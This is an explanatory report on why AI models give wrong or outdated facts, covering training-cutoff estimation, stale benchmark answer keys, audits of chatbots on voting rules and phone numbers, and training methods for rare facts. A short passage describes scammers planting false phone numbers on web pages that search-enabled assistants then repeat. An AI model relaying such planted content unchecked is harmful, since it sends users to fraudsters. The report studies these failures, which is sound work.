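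Li compared 30 models with and without thinking, and the results help connect the two studies. Thinking raised accuracy by only 2.3 percentage points on average, partly because some models refused more questions when they thought. It helped most on moderately obscure facts, such as the founding year of Hunan Normal University, and not at all in the most obscure tier. This is what we would expect if models have stored many of the moderately obscure facts but can't reliably recall them, and have never stored most of the very obscure ones.

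Whether a missing fact is absent or merely not recalled depends on the model. In the second most obscure tier, thinking raised the accuracy of the 1.6-trillion-parameter DeepSeek V4 Pro from 16.5% to 46.4%. Some of that gain could come from refusing less often, since Li scores a refusal as a wrong answer, but the gain still suggests that a very large model has stored many more obscure facts than it recalls when answering directly. Li's trend with size probably reflects both better storage and better recall, as the Gemma results do.

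Training models to recall more has a similar limit. Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, and Ma and Hewitt made models much better at answering TriviaQA questions but barely improved their accuracy on SimpleQA, where the models had rarely been right before the training.

When a leading model gets a fact from the opening of a Wikipedia article wrong, it has probably stored the answer, and asking again with thinking turned on may help. If a fact appears on only a handful of web pages, the model more likely never stored it. WikiProfile also leaves out facts that change. Thinking might help a model recall the phone number a village museum had when the training data ended, but not one the museum has adopted since.

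## Why do models give outdated answers?

If a village museum changes its phone number a month after a model's training data ends, the new number is not in the data, so the model cannot have learned it. A model a hundred times larger, trained on the same data, would be just as wrong.

But models also give outdated answers about things that changed well before the cutoff. *Set the Clock* (Zhao, Brumbaugh et al., 2024) tested the largest Llama 2 model on questions that had at least five different correct answers between 2000 and 2023. The model's cutoff is September 2022, but its answers matched the facts of 2019 better than those of any other year. The questions came from Wikipedia tables, so the training data very probably included newer answers to many of them.

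### A new fact is rare at first

Suppose ten new web pages a year give the museum's phone number, and all of them stay online. If the museum kept its old number for ten years and changed it a year before the cutoff, the training data would contain 100 pages with the old number and ten with the new one. It would take another nine years for the new number to appear on as many pages as the old one.

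Most of these pages give the number in the present tense and without a date. Training makes the model better at predicting all of them, and a model that matched the text perfectly would give the old number ten times out of eleven. Real models don't follow the counts so exactly, but GPT-J's error about the owner of Bell Labs shows that a model can be biased toward the answer that appears more often with a subject. For a fact that changed recently, the more common answer is usually the old one.

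A recent change is therefore a rare fact for a while, even if its subject is famous. This is probably why a model can name a football club's former coach as the current one even though the club appointed a new coach before the training cutoff.

### Estimating a cutoff from old versions of a page

Outsiders usually can't count the old and new versions of a page in a model's training data. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) found a way to estimate which version a model has learned best. They collected monthly versions of about 5,000 of Wikipedia's most edited pages, from April 2016 to April 2023, and measured how well each model predicted the first 512 tokens of every version.

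Their measure was perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log pᵢ)

N is the number of tokens, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave the ith token, based on the tokens before it. A model that gave every token a probability of 1/10 would have a perplexity of 10. Perplexity is usually lower for text that resembles the training data, so the month with the lowest average perplexity is an estimate of the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

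| Model | Wikipedia copy that the developers added | Version that the model predicted best |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, GPT-J and GPT-Neo | March 2020 | About March 2020 |
| LLaMA | August 2022 | Between 2017 and 2020 |
| RedPajama | March 2023 | Mid-2019 |
| FalconRW | None | About January 2020 |

RedPajama's effective cutoff was nearly four years earlier than the date of the Wikipedia copy its developers had added. Larger versions of Pythia and LLaMA had the same effective cutoffs as smaller ones, as expected of models trained on the same text.

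The method worked differently for news. When Cheng and colleagues tested *New York Times* articles from 2016 to 2020, perplexity started to rise in early 2020, when the models' web data ended. Newspapers rarely rewrite old articles, so the training data usually contains only one version of each.

These results show which version's wording a model has learned best, not which answer it would give to a question. Versions of a page from neighbouring months share most of their sentences, and Cheng and colleagues stretched each model's results to the same scale, which can make a small difference look large. The models are also old. Still, the training data for several of them is public, so the researchers could check their estimates against it.

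### How old versions get into the data

Much of the text used to train these models comes from Common Crawl, which regularly copies a large part of the web and publishes each copy as a "dump". A dump from 2023 contains whatever was online that year, including many pages nobody had updated since 2016. Cheng and colleagues searched RedPajama's data for text that closely matched the Wikipedia pages they were studying. More than 80% of the matching documents were versions from before 2023, although the data also contained the complete Wikipedia of March 2023.

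Developers try to remove duplicates before training, but their methods miss many of them. Cheng and colleagues found three kinds of failure:

- The developers of FalconRW's data excluded wikipedia.org, but copies of its articles remained on other websites.
- C4's developers deleted repeated passages of three sentences, but their method missed two documents that differed only in their spacing.
- Some RedPajama web data still contained exact copies after its developers had removed duplicate paragraphs.

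Even a perfect search for identical text would miss an outdated page, because the old and new versions differ. To remove the old page, software would have to detect that both pages describe the same thing and determine which is newer.

Removing duplicates can also make a model's knowledge older. Pythia's developers trained one version of the model on the Pile, a collection that by design contains three copies of Wikipedia from March 2020, and another on the Pile with duplicates removed. The second version had an earlier effective cutoff because the extra copies of Wikipedia no longer outweighed older copies of its pages from the web. Repeating the newest version of a page therefore seems to help, at least for a source as well organised as Wikipedia.

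### One model with three cutoffs

Calculating perplexity requires the probabilities a model gives to a text, which companies often don't reveal. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) needed only the models' answers. A language model drafted about 8,400 questions from news reports published between 2021 and 2025, and the researchers selected by hand 1,713 whose answers they considered unpredictable. The same language model scored the tested models' answers from 0 to 2. An algorithm then sorted the scores by date and looked for points where the average dropped sharply.

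For GPT-OSS-120B, which OpenAI released in August 2025, this produced three different cutoffs. Pęzik and colleagues give OpenAI's stated cutoff as July 2024, though *Re-Search* (2026) lists it as June 2024. The test detected a drop in September 2023. When the researchers asked the model for its cutoff, it gave September 2021.

Pęzik and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have trained the model to be cautious about what it knows, or that the model estimates its own knowledge poorly. The model may also have picked up the cutoff date from other text. Vu, Iyyer and colleagues noted in *FreshLLMs* (2023) that early versions of ChatGPT often began answers by mentioning a cutoff of September 2021. Copies of those answers have since spread across the web.

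OpenAI's stated date could still be right despite the gap between it and the detected date. GPT-OSS-120B averaged only 0.72 out of 2 on events before September 2023, compared with 1.67 for xAI's Grok-4 before its first drop. A model that misses many well-reported events may have seen some text from 2024 without learning much from it. After the drop, GPT-OSS-120B averaged 0.19 but declined to answer only 32% of the questions, so many of its other answers must have been wrong.

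If recent events are harder to learn because fewer documents describe them, smaller models' knowledge of the news should fall off at an earlier date. The results of Pęzik and colleagues fit this prediction. The table compares models with the same stated cutoff by the last drop the test detected in each.

| Family | Stated cutoff | Larger model | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (70B and 8B) | December 2023 | September 2023 | March 2023 |
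| Gemma 3 (27B and 4B) | August 2024 | May 2024 | January 2024 |
| GPT-OSS (120B and 20B) | July 2024 | September 2023 | July 2023 |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini | October 2023 | October 2023 | September 2023 |

This is consistent with the finding that Pythia and LLaMA models of different sizes had the same effective cutoff. Cheng and colleagues compared versions of the same page within each model, so their result didn't depend on how much the model knew overall. The algorithm may also have caused some of the gaps in the table. Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 3 27B each also had an earlier drop, and the algorithm may merge two drops into one when a smaller model's scores are low throughout.

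The earlier drops need a separate explanation. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 on events before February 2023, 0.93 between then and December 2024, and 0.05 after that. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that such a model may have trained mostly on data up to early 2023, followed by a lighter update. But at least 13 of the 35 models, from nine companies, had a drop in February 2023, and nine companies' training schedules seem unlikely to coincide so closely. Harder questions from that month onwards, or public web data that the companies have in common, would explain the drop better.

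Newer tests find smaller gaps between a model's stated cutoff and the date its knowledge ends. *FinCutBench* (2026), which uses financial questions, found that Claude Haiku 4.5's knowledge ends in February 2025. That matches Anthropic's date for reliable knowledge, although the training data run to July 2025. A model's knowledge can also extend beyond the stated date. *Re-Search* cites an audit that estimated an effective cutoff of July 2025 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, about two months later than the date in DeepSeek's own summary. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) points out that a stated cutoff may cover only the main training text and not the examples of good answers that developers collect later. Only the release date sets a firm limit, provided that nobody adds newer information to the model's instructions.

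### Steering a model towards a year

Researchers might be able to make a model choose a new answer over an old one if it has learned both. Zhao and colleagues tried two ways of doing this with Llama 2 70B. In the first, they added five examples and the words "as of year 2022, the answer is" to each question. In the second, they fine-tuned the model (trained it a little further) on 5,000 questions with their 2022 answers and no mention of the year. For the fine-tuning, they chose questions the model could already sometimes answer correctly, so that the training would change its preferences more than its knowledge.

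They scored the overlap between the words of each answer and the correct one, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Llama 2 70B | Match with the 2022 answer | Best match with any year from 2000 to 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 17.2 | 55.9 |
| With the year and examples added | 27.4 | 54.1 |
| Fine-tuned on 2022 answers | 27.9 | 55.4 |

Both methods raised the score for 2022 by about 60%, while the score for matching an answer from any year hardly changed. This suggests the model mostly swapped older answers for newer ones it had already learned. Fine-tuning on answers from random years did not shift the model towards the present, so the gain didn't come just from practice with the format. Questions that resembled the training examples also didn't improve more than others.

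The gap between 17.2 and 55.9 suggests that many of the unchanged model's errors were outdated answers, but it overstates how many. The questions had about 17 different answers on average, so some of the model's answers will match an earlier one by chance.

Fine-tuning helped about as much as a tenfold increase in size. The smallest Llama 2 model, with seven billion parameters, scored 17.6 for 2022 after fine-tuning, slightly more than the unchanged 70-billion-parameter model. But even the best score for 2022 was low, and the 70-billion-parameter model was easier to steer towards 2019 than towards 2022. Answers to questions about popular subjects improved most. Steering can help a model choose between answers it has learned, but the model may not have learned about a change that only a few pages mentioned before the cutoff.

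### Size and changing facts

A larger model with the same cutoff should do better on stable facts but hardly any better on facts that change quickly. Vu and colleagues tested this in April 2023 with FreshQA, a set of 600 questions. They called an answer never-changing if it almost never changes (the breed of dog that Queen Elizabeth II was famous for keeping), slow-changing if it typically changes over several years (the number of models Tesla sells) and fast-changing if it typically changes within a year (Brad Pitt's latest film). A fourth group contained false assumptions. FreshQA left out questions whose answers were likely to change more than once a week.

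The table shows the percentage of correct answers under the more lenient of two marking schemes. Each column covers about 125 questions. The three PaLM models, from Google, all had a cutoff in 2021.

| Model | Never-changing | Slow-changing | Fast-changing |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM, 8 billion parameters | 25.4 | 10.4 | 0.8 |
| PaLM, 62 billion | 35.7 | 15.2 | 4.0 |
| PaLM, 540 billion | 54.0 | 19.2 | 5.6 |
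| GPT-4 | 69.0 | 35.2 | 14.4 |
| GPT-4 with search results | 95.2 | 79.2 | 61.6 |

Accuracy rose by 29 percentage points between the smallest and largest PaLM models on never-changing questions, but by only five on fast-changing ones, from one correct answer to seven. Some of those seven may have been right by luck. For example, the TV series *Succession* won an Emmy in 2020 and was again the latest winner when the researchers wrote their paper, so a model trained in 2021 could give the right answer from old information.

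The last row shows the effect of FreshPrompt, the researchers' method for adding search results to a question. It sends the question to Google, collects short extracts with their sources and dates, and sorts them from oldest to newest. The model receives the ten newest extracts and five worked examples of how to reason from such evidence to an up-to-date answer. FreshPrompt raised GPT-4's accuracy on fast-changing questions by 47 points, far more than increasing PaLM's size did. Even with current search results, GPT-4 still got more than a third of those questions wrong.

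### Why newer models seem to know more

*Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) retested 13 recent models on 49 fast-changing FreshQA questions that require several steps of reasoning.

| Model | Correct without search | Correct with search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 69.4% | 85.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.1% | 75.5% |
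| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42.9% | 79.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 44.9% | 71.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 40.8% | 63.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.5% | 34.7% |

GPT-5.4 scored 69% without search, compared with GPT-4's 14%, but some of the difference may come from how old each model's knowledge was when it was tested. GPT-5.4's stated cutoff is August 2025 and Hu and colleagues tested it in 2026, so it could have learned any answer that hadn't changed since the cutoff. GPT-4 had a 2021 cutoff and was tested in 2023. By the survival formula, an answer that lasts one year on average has a 61% chance of still being right after six months but only a 14% chance after two years. Two models with identical recall could therefore get very different scores.

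When a newer model does better on changing facts, the cause may be its newer data rather than its size, since newer models are often larger and nearly always have a later cutoff. In the table, Qwen3.8-27B is newer than Qwen3-235B and has about a ninth as many parameters, yet it answered 22 questions correctly without search, against 20 for the larger model. That difference is too small to show that the newer model is better, but it does show that a much smaller model can match an older one on changing facts. Better training may have contributed. However, Li found that newer models of a given size know hardly any more obscure stable facts than older ones, so newer data is the more likely explanation.

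Comparing models of different sizes from the same family and with the same cutoff avoids the problem. *Search From the Start* (2026) tested two small models without search on an April 2026 version of FreshQA. The 400-million-parameter model correctly answered 9.0% of never-changing questions, and the 1.4-billion-parameter model answered 17.6%. On fast-changing questions, the scores were 6.1% and 5.3%. The margins of error are four or five points, so the scores on fast-changing questions are consistent with no change.

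Model size predicts accuracy even less reliably when products can search for current information. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested chatbots on questions about each day's news and found that the smaller Gemini Flash slightly outscored Gemini Pro.

### When the reference answers are out of date

Tests also become outdated. Most benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) have a fixed answer key, and if a fact changes, models get credit for the old answer. SelfAware, a benchmark from 2023, lists China as the country with the most people, so a model that correctly answers India loses a point.

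Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, checked the time-sensitive questions in five widely used benchmarks against search results from July 2025.

| Benchmark | Released | Time-sensitive questions with outdated answers |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 2017 | 37% |
| BoolQ | 2019 | 64% |
| Natural Questions | 2019 | 24% |
| TruthfulQA | 2022 | 37% |
| SelfAware | 2023 | 28% |

These percentages leave out the questions whose answers don't change, so the outdated share of each whole benchmark is smaller. Some of the apparently outdated answers may also still be correct, because the search process found the right answer only about 90% of the time in a sample the researchers checked by hand.

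Jiang and colleagues then counted how often eight models gave the current answer but were marked wrong because the reference answer was outdated. For seven of them, this happened on between 8% and 22% of the time-sensitive questions, depending on the model and benchmark. The eighth, GPT-4o mini, had a rate of 24.06% on Natural Questions, where 24.19% of the reference answers were outdated. This would mean it gave the current answer to almost every question whose answer had changed, which is hard to believe given its October 2023 cutoff. The researchers had also used GPT-4o mini to extract the current answers from the search results, so its tendencies and mistakes may have influenced both sets of answers.

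Models are more likely to give outdated answers when a benchmark supplies old text. BoolQ, for example, gives the model a passage to read before each question. Without the passages, Qwen2.5-7B agreed with current facts 2.7 percentage points more often than with the benchmark's reference answers. With the passages, it agreed with the reference answers 12.2 points more often than with current facts.

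Outdated reference answers penalise models with newer knowledge most, so an old benchmark can hide some of the benefit of a later training cutoff. To prevent this, FreshQA gives each question a date for its next review and promises regular updates. Even so, Hu and colleagues checked the reference answers to a set of questions from FreshQA and two other benchmarks, and 86% of the errors they found came from changes in the facts or the supporting web pages.

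## How often do AI products get phone numbers, prices and voting rules wrong?

Benchmarks mostly test models on their own, but the public uses products, many of which search the web before answering. Auditors test these products by asking ordinary questions and comparing the answers with official sources. American voting rules are good to audit because each state publishes its own, details can differ by county, and legislatures and courts keep changing them.

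### Voting rules

Three organisations ran such audits before the midterm elections of November 2026. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) covers two rounds of tests on ChatGPT and Google's AI search summaries. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) describes tests of six models for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven products. Its founder, Gardner (2026), announced the results in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, and McQue (2026) covered them for the American broadcaster NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*.

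| Audit | Date | Answers | What counted as wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States United, first round | September and October 2025 | 497, about six states | A factual error | 8.2% for ChatGPT, 6.9% for Google |
| States United, second round | January and February 2026 | 402, mostly about three states | A factual error | 0% |
| de la Fuente and colleagues | June 2026 | 900 in English, about ten states | Outdated or inaccurate information | 12% |
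| Gardner | October 2026 | Number not stated in the announcement | An outdated or inaccurate statement of fact | 13.9% |

These rates depend heavily on what the auditors counted as errors. De la Fuente and colleagues rated another 16% of the English answers as correct but incomplete, for instance because they left out a deadline or an accepted form of identification. Including those raises their figure to 29%. Gardner's figure falls to 5.9% if it includes only answers that could have led someone to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step.

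The error rate also depends on which questions are asked. Of the 2,400 answers De la Fuente and colleagues collected, 900 were in Spanish and 600 were responses to leading questions about disputed claims, such as voting by noncitizens. They chose their ten states partly because the rules there had recently changed or might soon change, so 12% is probably higher than the national rate would be.

States United's second round found no factual errors, partly because Google began replacing its written summaries of election topics with lists of links in early February 2026. All 79 Google answers that the researchers collected through one test account were lists of links, which are unlikely to state a wrong deadline. ChatGPT still wrote full answers and made no factual errors, but it left declared candidates out of 89% of its lists for governor. Much of this problem came from Arizona, where at least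 nine people were running and others could still join.

Products have probably improved since early 2024, when a test in Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* rated about half of the answers inaccurate. Anthropic acknowledged at the time that its model was "not trained frequently enough" to give real-time information about particular elections. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that the company Forum AI found a factual error in nearly 36% of answers about elections. It's hard to say how large the improvement is, because the two tests used different definitions and Forum AI's questions covered election news broadly, not just voting rules.

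### The dispute over test conditions

Gardner found that Claude gave wrong or outdated information in a third of its answers about voting, Microsoft's Copilot in a quarter, and ChatGPT in a tenth. For example, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones.

Anthropic objected to how the researchers tested Claude. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of the NPR story, part of the test used an API, the interface through which software sends questions to a model. Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active through the API. The nonprofit replied that it had compared Claude's API answers with those on the website and found them similar, but the comparison was internal.

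De la Fuente and colleagues also found a large gap between the two companies' models, rating 89% of GPT-5.5's English answers accurate and complete, against 64% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's. But they too used APIs for every model except Meta's Muse Spark, so their result doesn't settle the dispute. They typed the questions for Muse Spark into the public chatbot by hand, and it had the lowest score, 61%, so using the public version of a product doesn't guarantee better answers.

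Some of these results may already be out of date. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) announced on October 20 that ChatGPT now draws on deadlines and voting locations from Democracy Works, a nonprofit that compiles them with election officials. The June test of GPT-5.5 can't reflect that change.

### Old rules and missing details

De la Fuente and colleagues counted outdated answers separately from other inaccurate ones, and each kind made up about 6% of the English answers. Each model gave 150 English answers. DeepSeek V4 Pro relied on past elections in 20% of its answers, which accounts for about 30 of the roughly 54 outdated ones. The other five models averaged about 3%.

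Nearly every model nevertheless got some recent changes wrong. Arizona lets voters confirm their identity after an election if officials can't verify the signature on their ballot. Five of the six models gave the old limit of five business days, but the limit for 2026 was five calendar days. For the election on Tuesday, November 3, that made the deadline Sunday the 8th instead of Tuesday the 10th. In Pennsylvania, a court ruled in 2025 that officials can't reject an otherwise valid postal ballot just because the date on its envelope is missing or wrong. Every model missed this ruling in English, Spanish or both.

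When all the models make the same mistake, the cause may be the information available to them. No model scored above 70% on Arizona, and the best and worst were only 23 percentage points apart. De la Fuente and colleagues suggest that current information about the state was hard to find. But scores on Ohio ranged from 30% to 83%, so some models evidently handled the available information much better than others.

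Models also left out rules they could state when asked directly. Utah asks postal voters for four digits of identification, but officials can still count a ballot without them by checking the signature. When the question was about this rule, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature check. Only 4 of 36 answers to three broader questions about voting by post mentioned it. This resembles the recall failures that Calderon and Yona found, though a model may also omit a detail to keep an answer short.

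Spanish speakers received worse answers. The share of outdated or inaccurate answers rose from 12% in English to 18% in Spanish, and many more answers were incomplete. A lack of Spanish text may contribute, since only 15% of the official sources cited in Spanish answers in Gardner's audit were in Spanish. For 32% of voting questions in Spanish, the products refused, returned an error or gave no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English.

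### Phone numbers

Seer Interactive's *AI Models Provide Incorrect Phone Numbers 36% of the Time* tests seven products, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Perplexity, on 178 questions such as "What is Chase Bank's phone number?" The products gave a number 91% of the time, and 64% of those numbers matched one on the company's customer service pages. Seer is a marketing agency that sells services to help companies appear in AI answers, so it has a commercial interest in showing the problem is serious.

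The title treats the other 36% as wrong, but a number can be missing from those pages and still reach the company. The hotel group IHG lists several numbers by country. One AI answer instead gave a number from a consumer complaints site, and Seer accepts that this number may well reach IHG too. When Seer compared the answers with companies' Google business profiles instead, only 27% matched, possibly because those profiles often list a head office. The match rate depends heavily on which list an auditor treats as correct.

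The figures for individual products don't fit the overall figure of 64% either. Seer's accuracy figures range from 68% for ChatGPT to 89% for Gemini, so their average can't be 64%. The two sets of figures must be based on different measures or different answers.

Seer found that 93% of the numbers that came with a source appeared on the cited page. If those answers are typical, the products invented at most 7% of the numbers, and at least four fifths of the mismatches came from web pages. Only 41% of the citations were to companies' own sites, and the rest were to third parties such as GetHuman, a directory of customer service numbers.

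These were mostly large companies in banking, air travel and similar industries, whose numbers appear on many pages. Models may get small organisations' numbers wrong more often. When Seer's chief executive asked six models for the agency's contact details, four gave a phone number and only one was right. Seer is only one company, but it is more like the village museum than a national bank is.

### Prices and opening hours

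Error rates for voting rules and company phone numbers don't carry over to prices, which can change much faster. Anyone auditing a shopping assistant would have to record the shop's price at the same moment as the assistant's answer, or a price change between the two would look like an error.

The survival formula, exp(−t/L), gives a rough idea of how fresh the assistant's information must be. The lifetimes here are illustrative.

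| Fact | Mean lifetime | Chance that a day-old copy is wrong | Chance that a week-old copy is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening hours | 1 year | 0.3% | 2% |
| Promotional price | 2 months | 2% | 11% |
| Air fare | 1 day | 63% | 99.9% |

These errors assume that the assistant finds the right page and reads it perfectly, so they come only from the information going out of date. A week-old copy of a page does little harm for opening hours. For air fares, even yesterday's copy is wrong more often than right, so the assistant needs a direct connection to the seller's current data. Stock levels for popular products are a similar problem.

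### Four causes of a wrong number

A wrong phone number can come from the model, an old page, a confusion between two organisations or a scammer. The remedies differ.

| Cause | Where the number comes from | What web search can do |
|---|---|---|
| Invented number | The model generates plausible digits | Prevent the error if it finds a page with the right number |
| Outdated number | Training text or a web page from before the change | Correct the error if it finds a newer page, or introduce it by finding an old one |
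| Wrong organisation | A real number that belongs to someone else | Correct the error with the right page, or repeat a directory's mistake |
| Planted number | A page on which a scammer gives a false number | Introduce the error soon after the page appears |

It can be difficult to tell which cause is responsible for an error. In November 2026, the Spanish newspaper *El País* reported that an engineer called Fernando had received calls and messages meant for businesses. The Argentine newspaper *La Nación* carried the story as *El extraño caso del hombre cuyo número de teléfono...* (Pérez Colomé, 2026), and Radar Digital's *Gemini and ChatGPT disclose engineer's personal phone number* (2026) summarises it. At least eight people contacted Fernando between August and October. The first wanted a refund from an online pharmacy and sent a screenshot in which Google's Gemini Flash gave his number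 as the pharmacy's. Others asked about a gynaecological treatment, a used bicycle and a delivery of mangoes. A man looking for work as a cook had got the number from ChatGPT.

Fernando has had the number since 2021 and suspects it once belonged to a company. AI safety researcher Linda Petrini told *El País* that the number may have appeared on business pages that became training data. José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist, suggested instead that the models could have made it up. Google also described the problem as a possible hallucination.

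Pure chance can't explain the repetition. Spanish mobile numbers have nine digits and begin with 6 or 7, so there are at most 200 million of them. If AI products invented ten million numbers in three months, choosing evenly among all the possibilities, the chance that even one number would come up eight times would be less than one in a million. But as Hernández-Orallo points out, language models produce some sequences of digits more often than others, so the same invented number can come up repeatedly.

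An old listing is a weaker explanation. A single former owner of the number is unlikely to have been a pharmacy, a clinic, a bicycle seller and a restaurant, and an ordinary Google search for the number found nothing, though a deleted page could still have been in the training data. A good test would be to turn search off and ask the models for the phone numbers of many invented businesses. If Fernando's number kept appearing, it would be coming from the models' parameters, not a live web page.

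Another widely reported case involved no wrong contact details. The technology news site 404 Media received dozens of messages that seemed to be AI-generated, many asking for help with technical problems. EconoTimes' *ChatGPT Pointed Some Tech Support Seekers to 404 Media, Outlet Says* (2026) summarises the account that the site's co-founder, Jason Koebler, published on October 26. In the only case described in much detail, a Russian man had lost access to his Instagram account. ChatGPT advised him to contact journalists, named 404 Media and drafted an email. ChatGPT correctly identified the site as a news outlet, so any fault lay in the advice.

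Seer's audit began with a more dangerous error, a scam phone number that ChatGPT gave for Chase Bank. Seer took the example from a Reddit post and didn't trace the number to a web page. A scammer may have planted it, but the report alone can't establish that.

None of these cases gives an error rate. 404 Media's staff examined only a small number of conversations, and nobody knows how many people received Fernando's number without calling it. Such reports also over-represent some causes of error. Fernando learned of the errors because callers told him where they had found his number. If a model invents a number that nobody uses, the caller hears a recorded message and probably looks elsewhere, so no newspaper learns of the error.

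### Errors that search prevents and errors that it causes

The clearest sign in these audits that search helps is that answers without sources were worse. De la Fuente and colleagues had turned web search on, but the models sometimes cited nothing, probably because they hadn't searched. Only a third of those answers were accurate and complete, compared with about 63% of all answers in the two languages. Language may explain part of this gap, since models did worse in Spanish generally and fewer than one in ten of the uncited Spanish answers were complete.

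Search would probably have prevented many errors about election dates. DeepSeek gave dates from 2024 15 times, and the correct ones were easy to find on official websites. Search would also have helped with Fernando's number if the model had found and used the pharmacy's own contact page. But search was more likely the source of most mismatches in Seer's audit, because the numbers were on the pages the products cited.

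Planted information is a greater danger for rare facts. De la Fuente and colleagues note that manipulators target "data voids", topics with little reliable information. They found no sign of successful manipulation in the election answers, where 60% of the citations went to government sites and another 25% to civic nonprofits. A village museum's phone number is much more vulnerable, because two or three pages published by a scammer with a false number could outnumber the genuine ones.

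## Can changes to training make rare facts stick and keep facts current?

If models miss rare facts because few documents state them, developers can use software to write more text about those facts. They can also add storage that takes little compute to run, or train a model to recall more of what it has stored. When facts change after the training data ends, developers have to train the model on newer text or edit the facts stored in it.

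### Restating a fact in many ways

In a 2023 experiment, Allen-Zhu and Li trained small models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, similar to the biographies in their capacity tests. They then trained the models on questions and answers about half of the people, to teach the format, and tested them with questions about the other half.

A model trained on one biography per person could recite the text but answered only 9.7% of the questions correctly. When trained on five versions of each biography, with different wording and sentence order, it answered 96.6% correctly. Changing only the wording raised accuracy to 41%, while using five reorderings of the same sentences raised it to 70%.

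The researchers found the reason in the models' internal states. When a model was trained on a single biography of each person, its state just after the name contained almost no information about the employer. The employer became predictable only after the model had read the sentences that preceded it in the biography. The model had in effect learned that someone with this birth date and this university worked at Meta, so a question that gave only the name didn't lead to the answer. When a model was trained on five shuffled versions of each biography, all the details were predictable from the name alone.

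Chang and colleagues found little difference between identical copies and rewordings after 2,000 training steps, but they tested how well a model predicted the ends of sentences, not whether it could answer questions. Varied text seems to matter more for recall. This effect is probably weaker in commercial models, as with Jang and colleagues' invented capitals. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment, rewriting some people's biographies also improved answers about people with only one biography.

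### Generating text at scale

In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) use a model to turn a document into new training text. The model first lists ways to study the document, such as putting the events on a timeline or linking them to related facts. It then follows each suggestion to write the new text.

They tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with 3,449 obscure questions that Wikipedia articles answer, and with questions about companies' financial filings. Each method that generated text produced about four billion words for training. The table shows the percentage of questions the model answered correctly without access to the documents.

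| Training text | Wikipedia questions | Finding facts in filings |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 7.4 | 3.9 |
| Original documents, repeated | 15.9 | 18.4 |
| Paraphrases | 25.7 | 43.9 |
| Generated questions and answers | 47.9 | 44.2 |
| Active Reading | 66.3 | 61.5 |

The Active Reading prompt used for these results included a description of the type of test to prepare for, but the model still scored 63.3% and 66.2% without it. The generated questions and answers covered slightly more of the tested facts than Active Reading did, so coverage doesn't explain Active Reading's lead. Lin and colleagues think Active Reading did better because its text was more varied.

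They don't report the number of words per fact, but four billion words for 3,449 questions is about 1.2 million words per question. The model presumably learned other facts from the same articles. If each question's article contained 100 facts worth knowing, that would be about 12,000 words per fact, still far more than it takes to state a museum's opening date on a web page.

When Lin and colleagues added 4 or 16 times as many Wikipedia articles, accuracy on questions about the original articles fell substantially. Accuracy recovered when they used a much higher learning rate, which makes each update to the parameters larger, and included a large share of ordinary web text. They don't know why the ordinary text helped. Before accuracy recovered, one model named Geoffrey Hinton as the 2010 winner of an award he had won in a different year. This resembles the confusion between similar facts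 that Zhang and colleagues call overshadowing.

For their largest model, WikiExpert, they generated a trillion tokens from six million Wikipedia articles, or about 167,000 tokens per article. They mixed this text with an equal amount of ordinary text and trained the model on the mix four times. That came to eight trillion tokens, more than OLMo was trained on in total.

The extra training raised the score of WikiExpert, an eight-billion-parameter model, from 7.3% to 23.5% on SimpleQA, above the 17.1% scored by the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. But WikiExpert gained only two points on Natural Questions and four on TriviaQA, where the larger Llama stayed far ahead. Its scores also fell from 54.4% to 48.6% on a mathematics test and from 48.0% to 39.4% on a programming test. Restating text from a chosen source can therefore help a small model beat a much larger one on obscure facts from that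 source, while weakening its other abilities somewhat.

Developers still have to choose which sources to restate. WikiExpert's training would not help a model learn about a village museum that has no Wikipedia article. If developers restated the whole web instead, they would also create more copies of the museum's old phone number.

### Storage that takes little computation

A model normally uses the same parameters for many unrelated topics, so learning about one can erase what it learned about another. In *Pretraining with hierarchical memories*, Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues at Apple (2025) tried to prevent this by giving each topic its own parameters. They sorted 3.2 billion web documents into 16 broad topics, split each into 16 narrower ones, and repeated the split twice more. They then attached blocks of parameters to the topics. Training on a document updates only the main model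 and the blocks for that document's topic.

When a user asks a question, software finds the closest topics and loads their blocks. The largest version combined a main model of 1.4 billion parameters with a memory bank of 21.1 billion, but used only 153 million of the bank's parameters for each question.

The clearest gain was on the atomic numbers of chemical elements. For the fifth of elements that appear least often in the training text, accuracy rose from 17% to 83%, or from roughly four correct answers to twenty out of about 24. Across seven broader knowledge tests, the average rose from 51.3% with one general block of the same size to 54.9% with blocks chosen by topic. Adding memory to Llama 3.2 1B left its atomic-number score at 96.6%, because the model already knew nearly all of them.

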